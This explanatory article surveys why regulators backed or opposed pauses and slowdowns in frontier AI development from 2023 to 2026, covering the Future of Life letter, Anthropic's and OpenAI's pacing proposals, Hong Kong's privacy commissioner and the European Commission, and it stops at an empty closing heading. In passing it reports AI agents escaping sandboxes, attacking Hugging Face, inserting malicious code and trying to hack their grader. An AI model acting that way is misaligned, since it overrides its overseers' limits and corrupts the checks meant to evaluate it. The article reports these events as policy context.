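# Why regulators support or oppose pauses in frontier AI development

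## Calls to pause AI development and the regulators who answered them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called on these companies to pause or slow that work, and in 2026 the heads of several of the companies joined them. Most responses came from politicians and academics, but some came from regulators, the officials who enforce the law on personal data, competition, consumer protection or, in the European Union, AI itself. A few regulators supported a pause or slowdown, while others preferred to apply existing law or distrusted the idea of rivals slowing down together. Throughout the debate, a common complaint has been that developers do not make clear what their aims are, what data they use, or why they want to slow down.

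Very few regulators have taken a formal position. Most of their statements are speeches, articles or remarks, which bind nobody.

### What the proposals asked for

The earliest well-known call is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. In an FAQ published on 31 March, the Future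 of Life Institute (2023) conceded that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter, and that pranksters had added false names to an early version of the list.

The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could continue. The signatories also called for government measures such as new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The letter does not mention personal data.

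The letter was hard to act on for two reasons. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", which could have meant more computing power, higher test scores or something else. It also set a minimum length for the pause but no condition for ending it, so a lab could have waited six months, agreed on nothing and started again. In the end, no major developer paused.

In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. This time the proposal had no set length. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The target was also narrower. A company could still train a successor to any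 model then on sale, provided it was not trying to build superintelligence, so anyone enforcing the ban would have had to find out the company's goal.

By 2026 the pressure was coming from inside the industry. In July more than a thousand people at AI labs signed a letter asking for a way to pace development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so each advance speeds up the next. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their assignment, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within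 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he published no calculation to support this.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
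2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it.

Competition law is an obstacle to the step between companies because it restricts what rivals may agree with one another. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei therefore asked Washington to mediate such talks or to grant a narrow antitrust exemption, which would allow an agreement that the law might otherwise forbid.

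Amodei gave no end date and no figure for how slow is slow enough, but wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He had not wanted a pause in 2023, he explained, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, he wrote, so studying them for alignment problems (cases where an AI's behaviour departs from what its makers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying. This is a fair reply to half of the 2023 letter, but a weaker reply to the other half, which was about building institutions, because that takes time whether or not the models are worth studying.

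White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the plan, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Hassabis thought parts of it would need further review. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities", and a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused US organisations of fearmongering. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. Stan noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' own public statements.

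In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes safe AI is possible. He still wanted a slowdown, and now wanted the law to require some of it. His outline for legislation would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also cap the speed of AI-driven AI research to prevent unchecked recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

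OpenAI's version came in the same month and started from measurement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the $i$-th token, before seeing it, a probability $p_i$. The model's loss on that text is

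$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower is better. Under Pachocki's scheme each lab would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

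A week later, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a threshold that moves only when someone proves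 a safeguard is still a threshold, but it is about right as a description of what anyone could enforce on the day OpenAI published it.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported with his numbers in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower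 loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3.

Kaplan's other two objections were that a lab could respond to the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss figure looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost, or by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning the more likely source of models that drift from human intentions, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. He proposed tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss.

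Three and a half years after the first letter, the two companies were still discussing how to tell whether one model is more powerful than another, but they had begun to publish the data.

### Four things that go by the name of a pause

News reports use "pause" and "moratorium" loosely. Fortune (2023) described the open letter as a call for a six-month moratorium. A September 2026 Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), described the heads of the leading labs as calling for "a pause in the technology's development". Days earlier, Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training. These words refer to at least four different things, and a regulator can favour one while opposing another.

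A **development pause** is a halt to training AI models beyond some level of capability, either for a set time or until conditions are met. The 2023 signatories wanted one for the whole industry. The clearest actual case involved only OpenAI, which stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to seal it off from other systems. According to the company's account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the halt lasted from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Altman and Brockman later wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost" and used the episode to argue for shared rules, so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

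A **slowdown**, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in the speed at which models become more capable, without a full stop. The main example is Amodei's plan, in which training continues but companies take longer to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. A slowdown is harder to verify than a pause. An inspector can see whether a training run is going on, but to judge whether a company has slowed down, the inspector has to know how fast it would have gone otherwise.

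In a **processing halt**, a regulator orders a company to stop using certain personal data or offering a service in one territory, or the company formally commits to the regulator that it will stop. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, imposed one on ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, about a week after the date on the open letter. The order covered the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the chatbot there and restored it at the end of April, after changing what it told users and the control it gave them over their data. The Garante had not ruled on how capable OpenAI's next model might be, though the closeness of the dates encouraged people to confuse its order with the letter's call for a pause.

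An **enforcement moratorium**, unlike a pause on AI development, suspends AI laws or their enforcement and lets development continue. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In those months, "AI moratorium" in a headline could mean either a pause on development or a suspension of AI rules, and most supporters of one opposed the other.

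### Who counts as a regulator

A regulator here means a public body that enforces a law against companies. This excludes legislators and heads of government, who can change the law but do not apply it to particular firms. It also excludes bodies that only test or advise, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute examines frontier models, but companies can decline its tests more easily than they could decline a regulator's investigation. White reported in September that Anthropic could decide not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing.

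Data-protection authorities, or privacy regulators, enforce the law on the use of personal data and are independent of the government. They include the Garante, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data. In the EU they apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and the UK has its own version. Two GDPR rules bear directly on AI training. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them, which is difficult for a developer who gathers text from across the web to train a general-purpose model. The legitimate interests rule allows a company to use personal data without consent if the interest is real, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. A developer who relies on this rule must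 be able to say what the interest is, so a privacy regulator's complaint that a company's aims are unclear may have legal weight.

Competition agencies protect rivalry between companies, on the theory that it brings lower prices, better products and more choice. In the United States, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share this work. Consumer agencies protect buyers from deception and unfair treatment. The FTC does this too, so it can investigate the same AI company both for colluding with rivals and for misleading customers. Neither kind of agency is meant to judge whether a technology is too dangerous to build, but a consumer agency can act against false claims about safety.

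Unlike the other regulators, the European Commission enforces a law written for AI. Under the AI Act of 2024, its AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. Constantin observed that much of what Amodei offered in September was therefore already binding in the EU, and that Amodei's essay does not mention Europe. The offer and the Act do overlap on testing and incident reporting, but none of the four duties governs how fast AI is developed, which was the main thing Amodei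 wanted to change.

The Commission also enforces EU competition law and proposes legislation, and its president is a politician. The president's statements about the pace of AI carry political weight, but they are not AI Office decisions about any company.

### How a mandate shapes the answer

Each of these bodies would judge the same proposal by a different concern. If every frontier company agreed to stop training for six months, a privacy regulator would want to know what happens to the personal data already inside existing models, which the pause alone would not address. A competition official would see rivals agreeing to hold back their products, which is close to the textbook description of a cartel, whatever the motive. The AI Office would want to know whether the extra months produced better risk assessments.

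Regulators' positions on a pause depend on their legal powers as well as their purposes. An official who can order a company to stop using data, but not to stop making models more capable, can only voice support for a development pause. It is easier, and probably safer for the institution, to point to the law it already enforces. The argument that existing law is adequate may still be right, but it is partly self-interested, because a regulator who calls the law inadequate also admits that the office's authority is limited.

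A regulator's mandate does not fully determine its position on a pause, however. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner argued for one, while Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which has much the same job, told developers in April 2023 that data-protection law already applied to them. Both offices use the vocabulary of data, purpose and accountability, but their positions depended on how far each trusted companies and existing law to be adequate in the meantime.

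| Regulator | Date | Form of statement | Stance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | 2023 | Article | For a development pause | Risks to privacy were outrunning safeguards |
| Italy's Garante | March 2023 | Official order | Processing halt for ChatGPT; no ruling on a development pause | Poor information to users and no clear legal ground for using their data |
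| UK Information Commissioner's Office | April 2023 | Article by a senior official | Apply existing law | Data-protection law already covers generative AI |
| US FTC, with three other federal bodies | April 2023 | Joint statement | Apply existing law | AI has no exemption from the laws in force |
| President of the European Commission | 2026 | Public statement | For a slowdown | Safety of the most capable systems |
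| US competition officials | 2026 | Public remarks | Distrustful of a slowdown agreed between companies | Rivals could use it to restrict competition |

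## Why Hong Kong's privacy commissioner argued for a pause

Ada Chung Lai-ling, Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, responded to the 2023 open letter less than four weeks after its date, with an article on generative AI published in seven Hong Kong outlets on 17 April. The South China Morning Post ran the English version as *A short pause in development of powerful AI can ensure proper data*, while her own office, the PCPD, posted it as *Tech Firms Need to Develop AI Ethically and Responsibly* (2023). The case for counting her as a supporter of a pause depends mostly on the newspaper's headline.

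### The argument in the article

Chung started from personal data, which the open letter had not mentioned. Her premises were roughly these:

1. Developers train chatbots on huge amounts of material, reportedly copied from the internet, and some of it may be sensitive personal information.
2. Many developers keep their data sets secret and disclose as little as they can about how they gather them. People may therefore not know that a company has their data, and the collection may be unfair.
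3. Users' conversations may become training data for later models, so a company may reuse for one purpose what a person typed for another.
4. Nobody has settled how people can see or correct the data that developers hold about them, how to protect children, or how to keep the data secure.

She added that chatbots can produce inaccurate, discriminatory or biased output. In June, in a longer article for the magazine Hong Kong Lawyer, PCPD's *AI's Tipping Point* (2023), she matched the privacy problems to the city's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance. That law's principles cover fair collection, openness, retention, security, and access and correction, and they limit use in a way that resembles the GDPR's purpose limitation. Her complaints were therefore about possible breaches of a law she already enforced. That makes a pause harder to justify, because the usual response to a suspected breach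 is an investigation.

Chung quoted the Asilomar AI Principles on the need to plan carefully for advanced AI, and asked whether this was the moment for planning, management and "more importantly, control". She did not answer directly. But she pointed out, as a supporter of the letter might well do, that the signatories wanted only a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", and that other AI work could go on.

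She then wrote that, while the letter advocated a long pause "starting this summer", technology companies must assess how their systems affect privacy and ethics, and must follow laws and guidelines. (The signatories had in fact asked for the pause to start immediately.) Companies would have these duties whether or not anyone paused. The rest is mostly advice to developers to design for privacy from the start, remove identifying details from training data, and be open about data collection. In her office's version, she also welcomed a government proposal for an AI supercomputing centre in Hong Kong.

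The claim that "time is needed" to develop shared controls over training data appears only in the newspaper's summary under the headline, which editors usually write. Chung never wrote that a pause would produce such controls. Her office's announcement the same day, *Privacy Commissioner Publishes an Article* (PCPD, 2023), does not mention a pause. The short summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Hong Kong PCPD wants to work toward 'safe and healthy' AI ecosystem* (2023), does not mention one either.

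Twelve days later Chung returned to the subject in a letter for Hong Kong public radio, published in Chinese as 鍾 (2023), *人工智能系統有「機」亦有「危」* (roughly, "AI systems bring opportunity and danger"). She mentioned the open letter and asked again whether it was time to plan, manage or even regulate AI. This time she answered that generative AI was already an irreversible fact and that she favoured a cautious but open attitude, with laws, guidelines or standards that would not stifle the technology's long-term development. Her office repeated that recommendation in its English summary, PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2023).

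So Chung took the letter seriously and may have agreed with it, but in these three texts she did not ask for a pause in her own words.

### What a six-month halt would have fixed

Other people might make the argument in the headline, so it is still worth asking whether a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have led to proper privacy controls.

The six-month pause would have done little to limit data collection. A lab could have kept copying websites during the pause for use when training resumed. It could also have used the data immediately to train a weaker model that the pause did not cover.

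A pause would also not have required the labs to disclose their data sources. The shared safety protocols that the signatories wanted could have included disclosure rules, but the letter was about the safety of powerful systems. A pause would have led to privacy controls only if the labs had used the time to write rules that the signatories had not requested.

The other problems mostly concerned products already on sale. During a pause, people would still have typed private matters into ChatGPT, and existing models would still have made false statements about people. In her June article, Chung's example of a security failure was a March 2023 breach at ChatGPT that exposed titles from users' conversation histories, along with names, email addresses and the last four digits of some credit card numbers. Halting the training of GPT-4's successor would not have prevented that breach, because ChatGPT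 was already running.

A limit based on capability is also poorly suited to protecting privacy. Slides from a September 2025 summit, posted online by the Hong Kong Council of Social Service (HKCSS, 2025), describe a company that trained AI models on the records of 1.6 million patients without getting their prior consent or letting them opt out. The case is serious because of whose data the company used and how it got them. A rule against exceeding GPT-4 would cover such a project only if its models happened to be more capable than GPT-4.

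### Data that cannot easily be taken back

Chung's June article contains a better argument for a pause, although she did not use it for that purpose. She wrote that once outdated or inaccurate personal data has become part of a model, accessing, correcting or deleting it "could be difficult, if not impossible".

Erasing or correcting personal data in a language model is difficult because of how the model learns. A company can find and erase one person's entry in a customer database, but a language model has no such entry. During training, each piece of text slightly changes a very large number of numerical settings, and what the model can later reproduce about a person depends on many of them. The slides that HKCSS published describe a chatbot that kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. The developer said that it could not correct the answer by amending the training data. Developers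 can block certain answers, but the information may still be in the model. They can also train a new model without the data, but they would have to pay for the training again.

On this view, controls are easiest to impose before training. Waiting six months only delays a company, but training first may create a problem that no regulator could reasonably order it to undo. It therefore makes sense to wait if proper rules are on the way.

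This is a good reason to settle the data rules before a large training run, and it answers the complaint that a pause would do nothing for privacy. However, a pause would not help people whose data is already in GPT-4 or earlier models. The same reasoning also applies to any model trained on personal data, however weak, so it supports banning training until the developer can show that it obtained the data lawfully, which is a different rule from the one in the open letter.

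The length of the pause is a further difficulty. Chung suggested anonymisation as a way to remove all identifiers from training data. However, *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), by the German digital-policy association D64, responds to a consultation that started from the premise that complete anonymisation is generally not reliably possible with the amounts of data AI training requires. If that is right, a pause that lasted until developers could anonymise their data properly might be very long, and a six-month pause would probably end with the problem unsolved.

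### What her office did next

Chung's office went on to supervise how organisations use AI. It had already issued guidance on ethical AI in August 2021, and in 2024 it added a model framework for protecting personal data in AI systems. It carried out three rounds of compliance checks and reported the results in PCPD's *Implications of the Development or Use of Artificial Intelligence on Personal Data* (2024), PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025) and PCPD's 2026 statement of the same name.

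| Finding | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations checked | 28 | 60 | 60 |
| Used AI in daily operations | 21 | 48 | 57 |
| Collected or used personal data through AI | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Of these, assessed the effect on privacy beforehand | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Of these, retained the personal data | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Breaches of the ordinance found | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The record hardly addresses the concerns of April 2023, although it looks reassuring. The office checked how organisations in Hong Kong, such as banks, insurers, shops, schools and government departments, handled personal data when they used AI, but not how OpenAI or Google had gathered the text for their models. Even the local organisations were only partly open about using AI. In 2026, only 7 of the 24 that handled personal data through AI mentioned AI tools in their data collection notices. The figure had been the same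 a year earlier.

A dispute with LinkedIn was closer to Chung's original complaint. On 3 October 2024, the office wrote to the company about a default setting that let it train generative AI on Hong Kong users' data. LinkedIn stopped on 11 October, and Chung welcomed the decision in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Welcomes LinkedIn's Pause of Using Hong Kong Users' Personal Data* (2024). The pause covered only LinkedIn's processing of Hong Kong users' data, and the company could still develop models with data from elsewhere.

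The pause lasted almost 13 months. The office reviewed LinkedIn's plans until April 2025 and made recommendations, and the company promised to obey the ordinance and leave users in control. PCPD's *LinkedIn Will Commence Using Users' Personal Data for Training Generative AI Models* (2025) announced that training on Hong Kong data would resume on 3 November 2025. The pause gave the regulator time to negotiate and gave users more warning, but LinkedIn kept the default that had prompted the first letter, so users who objected still had to turn the setting off themselves.

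Chung's public position has moved closer to promoting AI. In a radio interview reported by The Standard, she said that Hong Kong had no AI-specific law but that privacy and intellectual property law already applied. She wanted to study other places' legislation before deciding on a direction. She told GovInsider, in *Proactive AI governance the mantra for HK's Privacy Commissioner*, that data-protection authorities should turn from policing to enabling innovation. In July 2026 her office and the government's Digital Policy Office launched an AI "sandbox" for personal data protection, according to 香港商報's *私隱專員公署及數字辦聯合推出「保障個人資料人工智能沙盒」* (2026).

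The following month the office issued guidance on AI agents, described in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026). The office warned that agents may have extensive access to personal data and may use it beyond its original purpose, and advised organisations to limit each agent to the information and systems it needs. Chung presented the guidance as part of the government's "AI+" policy and hoped people would embrace the technology "with confidence and trust".

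She did not repeat the idea of a development pause in any of these later statements. The simpler explanation is that she had never quite asked for one, but politics may also be part of the reason. *Hong Kong scrutinizes data practices as AI gains momentum* (Li, 2025) linked the office's 2025 review to Beijing's growing focus on AI. A regulator helping to carry out a policy of wider adoption is badly placed to ask for a halt.

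### Other data-protection officials

Clear endorsements of a pause by other data-protection officials are hard to find. The nearest German case in 2023 was Thomas Spaeing, who signed the open letter, according to the BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023). Spaeing chaired the BvD, a professional association for data protection officers, and was not a regulator. These officers advise organisations on the law and monitor compliance from within.

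His reasons also differed from Chung's. In the English version, EFDPO's *6-month pause for AI development* (2023), he complained that society was not planning for AI or monitoring it properly, while labs raced to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. This argument is close to the letter's own and requires no knowledge of data protection.

Pansy Tlakula, who chaired South Africa's Information Regulator, was also alarmed by the speed of change but did not ask for a pause. In a December 2023 column for TechCentral, she wrote that technology was changing faster than people could learn what privacy they were giving up, and faster than authorities and legislators could equip themselves to respond. Organisations had reported 1,262 data breaches to her office since 2021. Her argument supports a slowdown more directly than Chung's, because a slower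 pace would give regulators time to catch up, whatever data the next model used. But Tlakula asked for collaboration, adequate resources, education and compliance with the law, and said she was not arguing for "neo-Luddism".

Privacy regulators took a similar position in 2025, when their international forum, the Global Privacy Assembly, adopted a resolution on AI training data that Chung's office co-sponsored. According to the PCPD, more than 130 members adopted it unanimously. They reaffirmed that developers who train AI on personal data must obey existing data-protection law, and called for closer cooperation in enforcing it across borders.

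## Why the European Commission's president backed a slowdown

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported a slowdown in 2026 much more clearly than Chung had supported a pause in 2023. On 16 September she told the European Parliament in Strasbourg that it was time to slow down part of frontier AI development, and promised to bring the leading labs together to discuss how public authorities could help. She took the phrase "pace the frontier" from the essay Amodei had published four days earlier.

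The Commission's president backed a slowdown in her State of the Union address, a yearly speech that reviews the past year and sets priorities for the next. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) traces the practice to a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission. The speech helps the Parliament hold the Commission to account, but it places no duty on any AI company.

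### What she proposed

Von der Leyen warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible", as Soares and Jahangir (2026) reported in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She added that the chief executives of the leading labs were saying that "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She concluded, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

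She almost certainly used "self-recursive", which is not a standard term, to mean recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next one faster. This is one of Amodei's reasons for a slowdown. Suppose a company needs nine months to build one model, just under seven for its successor and about five for the one after that. A regulator who takes a year to assess the first model will finish after both successors have come out.

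However, self-recursive models are not a separate class that could be slowed down on its own. The same model can write a customer's website and improve a lab's training code. A rule against recursive self-improvement would therefore have to limit how labs use AI in their own research, as Amodei proposed in November. Von der Leyen did not address this.

Von der Leyen promised only modest steps. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives from the speech, commits officials to bringing the main frontier labs together to discuss "how Europe can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Companies would therefore still lead the slowdown, with public help. Von der Leyen also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. She did not suggest how much development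 should slow, or for how long.

### Relying on what developers say

Apart from the incidents, her case rested on testimony:

1. The heads of the most advanced AI companies say that it is time to slow down.
2. They build the technology, so they understand its dangers better than outsiders do.
3. Public authorities should therefore support a slowdown.

She stated the first and last steps of her argument but not the middle one. This kind of argument is reasonable. If an aircraft maker's engineers asked an aviation authority to ground the company's planes, few people would want the authority to ignore them.

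The labs have expertise in what new models can do, because their staff work with the models before anyone else can and know how often they misbehave in tests. But the conclusion depends just as much on how much a year's delay would harm hospitals or manufacturers, and on whether China would slow down too. Working with the models doesn't make the labs experts on those questions.

Von der Leyen was also in a poor position to check what the labs told her. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the policy organisation interface, told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. She thought Europe needed enough technical depth of its own, though it did not need to win the race to build the largest models. An authority without that depth has to take the developers' word for both the danger and the remedy. Europe therefore has a reason to care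 more about the part of Amodei's plan that gives outside evaluators access than about the part that limits speed.

The witnesses' commercial interest is harder to assess, because a slowdown could both hurt and help their companies. It would delay products that Anthropic and OpenAI hope to sell, and a statement is usually more believable when it goes against the speaker's interest. But an agreed slowdown would also protect whoever is ahead when it begins, because competitors would lose the chance to catch up quickly. Amodei and Altman may be sincere even if their companies could gain from the policy they recommend.

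More endorsements from the same companies do little to settle this. Nine days after the address, Forsdick (2026) reported in *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* that European executives at Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the calls for a slowdown. One of them, Pip White, heads Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel, so White's support is hardly independent of Amodei's.

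Developers also disagreed with one another. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued on X on 15 September, the day before the address, that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely. Von der Leyen's account of what "the people developing the technology" thought therefore left out the head of one of the largest companies developing it. Zuckerberg has an interest too, since Meta was trying to catch up with the labs that wanted to slow down.

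His argument is weak when applied to the danger she described. Customers can leave a company whose product harms them, so competition discourages that kind of harm. It does much less to discourage harm to others, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Still, because he objected, she could not simply defer to developers. She needed evidence beyond their opinions to decide which of them were right.

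The incidents were better evidence. Investigators can establish what an escaped agent did, regardless of who would profit from a slowdown. But they cannot establish from the incidents alone that slowing down is a better response than improving containment or banning certain experiments. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". The complaint seems fair about the remedy, because although von der Leyen had her own reasons to worry, she adopted the companies' proposed response as well as their warning.

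### Slower development or proof of safety

The Commission had sounded rather different on 14 September, two days before the address. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said then that the EU favoured innovation in AI, but that companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens if they wanted to operate there, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

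This was close to the Commission's usual line. Earlier that month its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had contrasted Europe's "regulation in advance" with American protections that often come through court cases, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. On 1 September the Commission had also sent more than 30 AI providers its first requests for information under the AI Act. Regnier said the requests were mostly about safety and copyright. None of this required anyone to develop AI more slowly.

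Regnier's and von der Leyen's positions are compatible but different. Regnier's condition was that companies prove a service is safe before selling it in Europe, which a company could do while developing its next model as fast as it liked. Von der Leyen was addressing the speed of development itself. The difference matters most in the case that worried her, recursive self-improvement. In its purest form, a lab trains a powerful model, never releases it, and uses it only to build a successor. Regnier's condition would not apply to that model, because the lab would not be offering it to Europeans as a service.

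Regnier expected companies to satisfy the authorities, whereas von der Leyen offered to help the companies with a project of their own. In the same address, she took Regnier's approach with social media platforms, announcing a proposed law, the EU Kids Act, that would require them to prove they are safe for children. She described frontier AI as dangerous on a much larger scale, but announced a discussion about it rather than a law.

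Even Regnier's version overstates the law, because the AI Act does not require companies to wait for a regulator's approval before releasing the most capable models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks. But he told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a credible plan for handling a system that nobody could show was under meaningful human control. Without such a plan, it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed to prove its model safe.

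Von der Leyen tried to connect safety with innovation by arguing that Europe could not unlock AI's possibilities without addressing its risks. She called herself an optimist about the technology. Her view is coherent, and Regnier could have agreed with all of it, but it supports safety rules in general rather than a slowdown in particular.

### Whether Europe can slow companies based elsewhere

Members of the European Parliament gave her idea a mixed reception. Sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). This is a serious practical objection, because European officials cannot easily slow down training runs elsewhere.

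Von der Leyen gave two partial answers in the address. She said that Europe did not have to develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, and she proposed working with like-minded countries. The first answer explains why Europe might be content to let others build the models, but not how to make them build more slowly. Cooperation with Canada and the UK would give Europe better tests and earlier warnings, but it would not bring in the United States or China, where most decisions about pace are made.

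Regnier's line suggests that access to the European market is a better answer. The AI Act covers companies that offer their models in the EU, wherever they train them, and few companies would lightly give up a market of 450 million people. But losing access to those models would also hurt Europe. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Soares and Jahangir that the EU had not effectively reduced its dependence on foreign technology. If a lab withheld its best model from Europe, European businesses would have to do without it while the lab went on training the next one.

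Supporting a slowdown was also easier for von der Leyen because the leading labs are mostly outside Europe. American officials who oppose one argue that it could give China an advantage, and they are defending their own companies' lead. Europe has no comparable lead to lose. Her endorsement is therefore weaker evidence that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its drawbacks than the same endorsement from the US government would be.

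It is unclear whether the promised talks with the labs had taken place by early December 2026. Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies. The Commission's list of initiatives scheduled its industrial AI plans for November but set no month for the meeting with the labs. At a summit in Dublin, national leaders discussed how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). That agenda is closer to Regnier's position than to von der Leyen's, since leaders can pursue both goals without asking any lab to slow down.

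### The Commission's position since 2023

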